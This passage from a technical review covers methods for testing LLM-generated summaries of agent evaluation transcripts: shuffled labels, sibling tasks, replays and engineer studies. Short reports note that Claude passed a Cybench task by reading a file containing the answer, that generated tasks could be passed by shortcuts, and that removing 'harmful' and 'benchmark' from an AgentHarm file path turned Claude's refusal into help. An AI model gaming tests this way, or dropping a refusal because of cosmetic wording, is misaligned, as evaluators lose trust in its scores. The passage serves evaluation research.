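| MathCAMPS, GPT-3.5 Turbo (5) | 3.67 | 2.40 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| MathCAMPS, Claude Sonnet (7) | 2.86 | 3.29 | 3.00 | 3.62 |
| MathCAMPS, Claude Opus (4) | 3.92 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| MathCAMPS, Claude Haiku (7) | 3.66 | 3.43 | 3.05 | 3.00 |
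| MMLU maths, GPT-3.5 Turbo (5) | 4.47 | 2.93 | 2.40 | 4.53 |
| MMLU health, GPT-3.5 Turbo (2) | 3.50 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

Stringham and colleagues' conclusion that direct prompting nearly recovers the patterns seems generous. They checked the ratings by hand and found that a description rated 4 was usually detailed enough, but one rated 3 often omitted key aspects and could mislead. Most of the direct method's scores are between 3 and 4. Its best score, 4.47, is on the MMLU maths questions, where every subject counted as a failure pattern. A method could score well there by listing the topics in the data, without using any information about the model's errors.

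The direct method beat D5 in six of the seven rows, although it never saw a question the model had answered correctly. Comparing failures with passes may still be necessary, because the rating measures only whether a method's descriptions include the known patterns. Describing a topic that is just as common among the right answers doesn't lower the rating. Stringham and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automatic way to assess the full set of patterns a method produces. They also told the methods how many patterns to find, which an engineer wouldn't know.

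Adding the model's reasoning to each question sometimes lowered the scores, which should concern anyone who analyses transcripts. D5's score for Claude Opus, for example, dropped from 3.33 to 2.42. In such cases, the descriptions contained more generalities about how complex a problem was or how many steps it needed, and less about the mathematics involved.

Even a correct description can mislead people if its limits are unclear. In a separate part of the study, 20 people learned descriptions of a model's strengths and weaknesses, and 18 of them became better at predicting its mistakes. But on questions about moral scenarios, their accuracy fell from 64% to 12%, probably because they applied a description that said the model was good at sociology.

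### Are planted patterns too easy?

The main objection to these tests is that planted patterns are cleaner than real ones, so the results overstate how well the summariser performs. The evidence supports this. Plumb and colleagues' tools found far fewer blind spots in photographs than in drawings, even though the researchers lowered both matching thresholds from 80% to 50% for the photographs. They warn against treating scores on the drawings as estimates of real performance. Chirkova and colleagues' groupings of failure notes were also much closer to the correct groupings for synthetic notes than for real ones.

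An easy test is informative when a summariser fails it. If a tool cuts off its output in 20% of the runs, with the same warning each time, and the summary doesn't mention it, the summariser is unlikely to find a subtler fault that is equally common. A pass is much weaker evidence, since it only rules out the worst problems.

Easy tests can also show what makes patterns hard to find. On both drawings and photographs, the tools generally did worse when there were more blind spots and when the blind spots were defined more narrowly. The ranking of the tools was less reliable, because Spotlight beat Domino on the drawings but did much worse on the photographs. A team should therefore be wary of using planted patterns to choose between two summarisers that both do fairly well.

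More realistic tests are harder to score. The researchers excluded 25 of the 90 photograph experiments because the classifier hadn't learned all the blind spots they had tried to plant. An agent could likewise get around a planted fault, such as a missing library, by writing its own function. The team should therefore check which runs show the planted fault before it scores the report. It also can't treat every other finding as false, because real runs contain faults that nobody planted.

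### Shuffling the verdicts

A *shuffled-label test* measures how readily a summariser reports spurious differences. The team keeps the transcripts but reassigns the pass and fail marks at random, then asks the summariser how failing runs differ from passing ones. Because the marks are now unrelated to what happened in the runs, any difference it reports is due to chance or a misreading.

In an invented example, a corpus has 120 failed and 80 passing runs. The team runs the summariser once with the true verdicts and five times with shuffled ones. The team then uses a scanner with no access to the verdicts to measure the gap for each reported difference.

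| Verdicts | Differences reported | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| True | 12 | 31 points |
| Shuffle 1 | 7 | 14 points |
| Shuffle 2 | 9 | 17 points |
| Shuffle 3 | 6 | 12 points |
| Shuffle 4 | 8 | 19 points |
| Shuffle 5 | 10 | 15 points |

On data with no real differences, the summariser reports eight on average. This suggests that up to about eight of the 12 differences in the real report could be false. This is only a rough guide, because a summariser that always writes ten findings would write ten on this data too, even if all ten of its findings on the real data were true.

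The sizes of the gaps help to rank the findings. Suppose three of the 12 differences have gaps above 19 points, the largest gap in any shuffled report. Those three deserve attention first, because the other nine are no larger than gaps the summariser finds in noise. With only five shuffles, though, the true verdicts would have a one-in-six chance of producing the largest gap even if they were no more informative than the shuffled ones. With 19 shuffles, that chance falls to one in 20.

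Running the analysis 19 more times can be expensive. An Insights Generator report on SpreadsheetBench cost about $17 with Claude Opus 4.6, so 19 would cost about $320. Manglik and colleagues also ran their system on GLM-5.3 Flash for about $8 per report, so 19 would cost about $150, but the result would then apply only to the system running on GLM-5.3 Flash.

If each task has several runs, the team should move whole sets of verdicts from one task to another. Shuffling runs individually would spread the failures evenly across tasks, making large chance differences rarer than they are in real data. Shuffling within each task instead checks whether a difference comes from task difficulty. Hard tasks keep their high failure rates, so a difference that remains after this shuffle probably reflects which tasks are hard.

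The test also requires transcripts that don't reveal the true verdict. The team can remove the grader's output, but not other clues, such as a run that stops halfway through a calculation. If such a run is labelled a pass, the summariser might report a fault in the grader, which would be reasonable given its data. The team should count those reports separately. Because shuffling changes only the verdicts, the test can't detect whether the summariser invents behaviour in individual runs or misses patterns.

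### Repeating the summary

To test whether findings are repeatable, the team reruns the whole analysis from the same transcripts and compares the two lists of findings. Two reports can group the runs differently and still contain the same main findings, so this test doesn't measure whether the clusters are stable.

A language model can make mistakes when it matches reported insights to planted ones. When Sahu and colleagues had their judge match all of them in one step, it often paired an insight with the wrong one when a better one was available. Scoring each pair separately was slower but more reliable.

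Suppose the first report has ten findings, the second has eight, and five appear in both. If all the findings are true and the two reports are independent, one can estimate the total number of patterns in the same way that biologists estimate a fish population from two catches:

total ≈ 10 × 8 / 5 = 16

The two reports contain 13 different findings, so about three patterns would be missing from both. The true number could be much higher, because two reports by the same model tend to include the same easy patterns and omit the same hard ones, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. False findings that appear in only one report raise the estimate.

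A finding that appears in both reports is less likely to be an accident of sampling, but the model may have made the same mistake twice.

Manglik and colleagues had each system write three reports on SpreadsheetBench and three on Humanity's Last Exam, but the reports' average scores don't show whether the same findings recurred. Sahu and colleagues' five repeats show that a generic goal can make summaries less consistent. With GPT-4o, the standard deviation of AgentPoirot's summary score was 0.03 with specific goals and 0.12 with the generic one. The increase was similar with GPT-4 Turbo, but the standard deviation hardly changed with Llama 3 70B.

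Using a model from another family is a stricter test, because it can expose mistakes peculiar to the first model. If the reports disagree, the team still has to read the runs to find out which is right. Agreement is some evidence that the reports are right, but the two models may make the same mistakes.

The second model also has to be able to produce a report. Manglik and colleagues couldn't get one from an open version of Qwen 3.8, whose context window was too small for their system, or from Llama 4 Maverick, which didn't call tools reliably. They compared reports written with different models mainly by quality and usefulness, which again doesn't show whether the models found the same patterns.

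### Lists pooled from the tested systems

When nobody knows the true patterns, researchers may instead use a list pooled from the tested systems' findings. Manglik and colleagues made such a list and used it to measure *coverage*, the share of the list that each report includes. However, a pattern that every system missed will not be on the list.

Suppose a corpus contains 20 patterns and the systems together find 12. A report with 11 of those 12 has a coverage of 92%, but it contains only 55% of the patterns in the corpus. Adding more systems helps only if they find new patterns, and systems that use the same model may not find any. The main systems in this comparison used the same model.

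The rule for coverage was also very lenient. A report received credit for a pattern if it cited at least one run that the pattern's original findings had cited, even if it cited that run for another reason. On the professional tasks, a single coding agent reached 97% coverage although it lost all its paired comparisons and averaged 0.45 out of 3 on the rubric. Manglik and colleagues acknowledge that coverage isn't an independent measure and leave it out of their main results.

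Even the length of the list depends on the model that compiles it. Claude Opus 4.6 listed 35 patterns and GPT-5.4 listed 27 from the same reports on the professional tasks.

A pooled list can still help a team compare systems, since it shows which patterns one report contains and another lacks. To learn what all the systems miss, the team has to add patterns from outside the pool. It can plant some in the data before the systems summarise it, or ask a person who hasn't seen any of the reports to read a random sample of runs.

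## Testing a pattern by prediction and repair before acting on it

Suppose a summary contains the claim "The agent finishes the calculation but stops without saving the file the task requires". If this pattern is real, the agent should fail new tasks that require a file more often than matched tasks that don't. If the missing file causes the failures, a scaffold that checks for the file before letting the agent stop should reduce them. A team can test both predictions before relying on the claim.

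### Predicting failures on new tasks

Testing the first prediction requires pairs of tasks that differ only in the condition specified in the pattern. Both tasks in a pair could use the same data and calculation, with one requiring the result in a file and the other requiring it in the agent's closing message.

Suppose the agent attempts 40 such pairs. In 14 pairs it fails only the file version, in 3 it fails only the message version, and in 23 it gets the same result on both. If the file made no difference, the 17 pairs with different results should split about evenly, and a split at least as lopsided as 14 to 3 would have a probability of about 1.3%. The team should still read the 14 failures, because saving a file is an extra step and the agent might have tried to save and made a mistake, which is a different fault.

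Some benchmarks have this kind of comparison built in. According to *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), agents on ChainSWE fixed 58.9% of bugs when the experimenters reset the code repository beforehand, but only 36.5% when the agents inherited its existing state.

### Recurrence in ProbeAgent

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) automates part of this test. The model GPT-5.6 Sol explains what the agent did wrong in a failed run, at what point, under which task condition, and what it should have done. It then builds *sibling tasks*, which keep the condition but change the subject, data or output format. For example, a task to analyse a CSV file and save a report might become a database query whose result the agent must save as JSON. The same agent attempts each sibling, and GPT-5.6 Sol judges whether the same error recurs.

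The search produced 239 explanations, of which 119 reached this test before the budget ran out.

| Result on the sibling tasks | Explanations | Share of those with at least three siblings |
|---|---|---|
| Error recurred in at least two-thirds of them | 20 | 21% |
| Error recurred in fewer | 26 | 28% |
| Error recurred in none | 48 | 51% |
| Fewer than three siblings tested | 25 | |

Half of the properly tested explanations did not recur at all. They may still be correct about the original run, but changing the agent's prompt based on one of them would probably help little on other tasks.

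An explanation in the top row may not describe what the agent usually does, because a sibling counts if the error appears in any attempt, and the search normally included three attempts per task. With three siblings and independent attempts, an error the agent makes 30% of the time would reach the top row 73% of the time. An error it makes 10% of the time would have a 39% chance of not appearing in any of the nine attempts.

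More importantly, Huang and colleagues did not run control tasks without the proposed cause. Suppose an agent stops early, and the proposed explanation is that its calculation was long. If the agent stops early just as often after short calculations, sibling tasks with long ones will still reproduce the error, and the explanation will pass the test even though length is irrelevant.

ProbeAgent's main result is a set of 536 failure descriptions, drawn from 1,244 failures by 22 combinations of model and scaffold on tasks derived from 10 benchmarks. Few of the descriptions have passed the sibling test. Of the 565 groups behind them, 361 contain a single failure, 404 have no linked sibling test, and only 33 are linked to an error that recurred in at least two-thirds of the siblings. The descriptions seem accurate. In a check covering 30 failures, two annotators accepted 90.0% of the descriptions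 as fitting the failures assigned to them and rejected 83.3% of similar descriptions from other groups. But those failures had already happened, so the check doesn't measure prediction.

New tasks can also be faulty. In 1,451 rounds of task-building, automatic tests rejected 349 candidates and a reviewing model rejected another 638, most often because an agent could pass by a shortcut without doing the intended work. When Huang and colleagues checked 20 accepted tasks by hand, six had a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format. A team that builds its own test tasks should read them before attributing failures to the agent.

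### Repairing the InterCode test machine

*Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of a repair. GPT-4o attempted 79 security puzzles from the InterCode benchmark five times each and solved 68.6%. The researchers used Docent to group the reasons GPT-4o got stuck and noticed that it often tried to run programs that weren't installed on the test machine. After they installed 14 packages, the solve rate rose to 78%, or about 37 more successful runs out of 395.

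Transluce's announcement attributes the gain to "simply adding those packages", but the researchers also turned on network access in the same update. One task requires the agent to download a program, which it could do reliably once it had access. Two of the new packages, whois and factordb-python, also work by looking things up online. The result is good evidence that the test machine was limiting the agent's performance. Measuring how much the packages contributed would require another run with the packages but no network access.

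The container for UK AISI's version of *InterCode*, in Inspect Evals, includes extra packages commonly used to solve the tasks. Anyone comparing InterCode scores should therefore check which packages were installed on each test machine.

After the repair, 11 tasks remained unsolved in all five attempts. Four were broken, and the agent solved five of the other seven with hints or edits from the researchers. In one task, they told it to look at a file named "hidden". In another, they searched online for where on the disk the answer might be and suggested that location to the agent. Because such hints contain part of the solution, they show that the agent can do the rest, but not that it had been close to solving the task alone.

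Meng and colleagues made a smaller edit to the AgentHarm error messages that contained the evaluation's file path. In a transcript where Claude had refused to help, they replaced "benchmark/harmful_tools/" with "tools/", and Claude then helped. This suggests that the path contributed to the refusal, but they don't report how often they repeated the test. The edit removed both "benchmark" and "harmful", so either word could have mattered.

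### Replaying a run with one change

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies single edits across whole sets of failed runs from Magentic-One, an agent running on GPT-4o. A model divides each failed run into stretches that begin with a new plan, and suggests one possible mistake in each. It then rewrites the plan or an instruction at the suspected mistake, and the agent continues from there three separate times.

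| Verdict | Rule | Proposed mistakes (of 234) |
|---|---|---|
| Validated | At least two of three replays succeed | 49 (21%) |
| Partly validated | Fewer succeed, but in at least two the agent follows the edit and gets noticeably further | 16 (7%) |
| Refuted | In at least two the agent follows the edit but gets no further | 46 (20%) |
| Inconclusive | Everything else | 123 (53%) |

More than half of DoVer's hypotheses were inconclusive, although Ma and colleagues conclude that it confirms or refutes most of them. Often the agent could not carry out the edit. In one case, the model instructed the browsing agent to jump to the end of an article, but the agent had no tool for that. After the researchers added such a tool and improved the handling of PDFs, DoVer could solve three previously inconclusive cases.

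The refuted hypotheses are useful because they stop engineers from pursuing a wrong diagnosis. In one run, the model's diagnosis was that the browsing agent had failed to find a data file, but the agent had already opened it. In the replay, the agent opened the file again and still failed. However, a correct diagnosis can also be classed as refuted if the run contains a second fault that the edit doesn't fix.

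The validated cases are harder to interpret, because Ma and colleagues compare the replays with the original failure rather than with fresh replays of the unedited run. In Canale and Soulis's experiments with another agent, 27.7% of placebo continuations from random steps succeeded. At that rate, an edit with no effect would count as validated 19% of the time. Replays would probably succeed by chance much less often on Ma and colleagues' hardest set, where the agent had failed 26 of 28 tasks. Chance successes could matter more on their easiest set, where they validated 35% of the hypotheses.

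A replay must also start from the same state as the original run. Canale and Soulis re-execute every recorded action and check that each result matches byte for byte before they change anything. Even then, the agent may act differently. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) attributes some of this variation to how shared servers process requests, which affects a model's output even at a temperature of 0, which is meant to remove randomness. It therefore recommends comparing distributions of outcomes and reporting how often replayed actions match the originals. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* points out that *Causal Agent Replay* does not report that match rate itself. A faithful replay does not by itself show that a repair would work, and *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) explicitly does not draw that conclusion from matching observations.

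### Engineers working from a report

Replays test the diagnosis of one run. To test whether a whole report helps, Manglik and colleagues gave reports to professional engineers and measured how much the engineers improved the agent's scaffold. On SpreadsheetBench, 12 engineers had 90 minutes each. Half were randomly assigned a report by Insights Generator and half a report by CC Subagents, and none were told which system had written theirs. They could change the prompts and the agent's loop, but not the model or the number of turns. On APEX-Agents, the benchmark of professional tasks, 16 engineers had two hours each.

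| Scaffold | SpreadsheetBench (100 held-out tasks) | APEX-Agents (144 held-out tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 27.0% | 19.44% |
| Modified with CC Subagents report | 43.2% | 18.40% |
| Modified with Insights Generator report | 57.4% | 20.49% |
| p-value for the difference between reports | 0.016 | 0.053 |

The SpreadsheetBench difference is large, at 14.2 points (95% interval 3.6 to 24.8), and it remained significant whichever engineer the researchers left out. The APEX-Agents difference amounts to about three tasks.

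Every engineer using the same system's output received the same report. The low p-value on SpreadsheetBench is therefore evidence that one particular report was more useful than another, but not that the Insights Generator usually writes more useful reports. The study also had no group without a report. The engineers had the transcripts and a coding assistant, so some or all of the improvement might have happened anyway.

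The gain over the unmodified scaffold is less certain than the gap between the reports. The table lists a baseline of 27.0%, but the engineers' briefing listed 44% on the 50 development tasks, and the unmodified scaffold scored 41% to 44% in the automated SpreadsheetBench tests. The tasks differed, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the scaffold ran GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6. If the true baseline was near 44%, the rival report didn't help and the Insights Generator's report added about 13 points instead of 30. The APEX-Agents baseline of 19.44% is also uncertain because it comes from a single run. Over five automated trials, the unmodified scaffold averaged 21.4%, higher than the engineers' average with either report.

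### A coding agent with and without a report

Manglik and colleagues' automated test does include the missing groups. In each round, a coding agent edits the scaffold, the new version runs on the training tasks, and the analysis system writes a new report for the next round. A separate set of validation tasks determines when to stop and which version to keep. The test score comes from other held-out tasks.

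| What the coding agent received | SpreadsheetBench, trial 1 | SpreadsheetBench, trial 2 | APEX-Agents, round chosen by validation | APEX-Agents, best test round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insights Generator report | 80% | 87.9% | 28 | 42 |
| CC Subagents report | 76% | 81.8% | 23 | 32 |
| Transcripts, no report | not run | 82.8% | 39 | 39 |
| Neither | 80% | 75.8% | 35 | 35 |
| Unmodified scaffold | 41–44% | not run | 30.8 | 30.8 |

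The SpreadsheetBench columns use the round chosen by validation, and the APEX-Agents figures are tasks solved out of 144.

On SpreadsheetBench, the Insights Generator's reports tied for first in one trial and came first in the other. On APEX-Agents, the result depends on how one picks the round. In practice a team would have to pick it using the validation tasks, and with that choice the agent with the report did worse than the agent with raw transcripts, the agent with neither, and the unmodified scaffold.

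The agent with the report beat the agent with transcripts only when comparing their best test rounds, which a team can't identify without looking at the test scores. That comparison also favours the agent with more rounds, and the agent with the report had seven while the other had two. The unmodified scaffold's score varied between trials with a standard deviation of 2.6 tasks. If all rounds were equally good and varied by that much, the best of seven would on average beat the best of two by about two tasks, which is most of the observed three-task gap (42 versus 39).

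These results don't show that raw transcripts are better than a report. Each APEX-Agents figure comes from a single trial, and the validation score predicted the test score poorly on that benchmark (a correlation of 0.25, against more than 0.9 on SpreadsheetBench). But the evidence doesn't justify paying about $174 a round for reports on tasks like those in APEX-Agents before trying the transcripts alone.

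### Why a successful repair does not prove the cause

The agent with neither transcripts nor a report raised the SpreadsheetBench score from 41% to 80% in its first round by reading the scaffold's code and making sensible improvements. If it had also been given a report full of false findings, the same rise could have seemed to confirm them.

A repair can also work for a reason other than the stated one. In the invented run about a shop's March revenue, the agent included cancelled orders because it never opened notes.txt. A summary might attribute the error to a misunderstanding of cancelled orders, and an engineer might add "exclude cancelled orders" to the prompt. The run would then pass, but in the next task the agent would still ignore the notes, which might contain a rule about refunds. Ma and colleagues found that several different edits could each repair the same failure, so one successful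 edit doesn't establish the cause.

Failed tasks can also pass after a repair by chance. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 tasks and fails 50 of them. If an engineer makes a useless change and reruns only those 50, about 25 will pass. The engineer should therefore also rerun the unchanged agent on the same tasks as a control.

An improvement is more convincing when it appears where the pattern predicts. If the check for a saved file works for the stated reason, the failure rate should drop on tasks that require a file and stay about the same on others. If it dropped equally on all tasks, that would suggest another explanation, such as the extra turn the check gives the agent. The transcripts should also show fewer missing files, and the number should rise again when the check is removed.

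Suspicious passes can be tested in the same way. Claude had solved one task on Cybench, another set of security puzzles, by reading a file that contained the answer. When Meng and colleagues removed the answer, Claude failed all ten further attempts, so the leak very likely explained the original pass.

### Why repairs need held-out tasks

An engineer who studies 50 failures can easily write instructions that fix those 50 and little else, as with the cancelled orders. Scores on the same tasks would overstate the benefit. Trying many versions causes a similar problem, because the highest score is partly due to luck. A team therefore needs one set of tasks to learn from, a second to choose between versions, and a third to test the chosen version once, at the end.

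Held-out tasks can also show that a change did harm. In its second round, the coding agent working on SpreadsheetBench without a report added an instruction to the scaffold to write a best estimate rather than leave a cell empty. The grader required some cells to be blank, and the test score fell from 80% to 58%. The validation score fell too, so the selection rule kept the earlier version. On APEX-Agents, a change made with the Insights Generator's first report caused the agent being tested to write plans instead of answers. The next report identified the problem and the coding agent undid the change, so a new summary can help check a repair even when a summary wasn't needed to find one.

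Repairs to the test itself, such as the InterCode packages, are instead best checked on the tasks they affect, because the aim is to measure the agent properly on those tasks. The old scores came from a different test, so the team should then rerun every system it wants to compare.

### How much evidence each decision needs

Few decisions need all of these tests. If *p* is the probability that a claim is true, *G* the gain from acting on it when it is true, and *L* the loss when it is false, acting is worthwhile when

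*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

Suppose a prompt change would save 20 hours if the claim behind it is right and waste two if it is wrong. The change is then expected to save time if the claim's probability of being right is above 2/22, or about 9%. A claim that still looks right after a quick reading of its cited runs will usually be well above that threshold. Testing the change on held-out tasks is still worthwhile, since a bad prompt can break tasks that used to pass.

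Removing a task from a benchmark does more harm if the claim is wrong, because it changes every system's score. Teams may also be tempted to drop the tasks their own agent fails. A task that every tested agent fails isn't necessarily broken. Huang and colleagues reran the reference solutions for nine such tasks, and all nine passed. Before removing a task, a person should identify a specific defect, such as the stored answer in one InterCode task that was out of date because an internet address had changed owners.

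A published prevalence is hard to take back once others have quoted it, so it needs a proper recount before publication. For a release decision, the loss from acting on a false pattern could be far greater than the gain from acting on a real one. If the loss were 1,000 times as large, the pattern would have to be at least 99.9% likely to be real, and no summary comes close to that level of certainty. A release decision also usually depends on a claim that something doesn't happen, such as "the agent does not delete users' files", and a summary that doesn't mention deletions is very weak evidence for that claim.

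| Decision | Cost of relying on a false claim | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Read more runs | A few hours | The claim itself, with citations to runs that exist |
| Change a prompt | Wasted work, or a new fault until someone notices | Cited runs that show the pattern when read in full; before keeping the change, a gain on held-out tasks over a fresh run of the unchanged agent |
| Drop a task | Wrong scores for every system compared | A specific defect confirmed by a person, a rule that ignores which agents passed, and scores with and without the task |
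| Publish a prevalence | A wrong figure that others repeat | A named set of runs, a recount with a scanner validated against blind human labels, and a range |
| Clear a model for release | Harm to users, some of it irreversible | A separate search of all runs for each serious behaviour, with a measured miss rate; new tasks designed to provoke it; people reading the closest cases |
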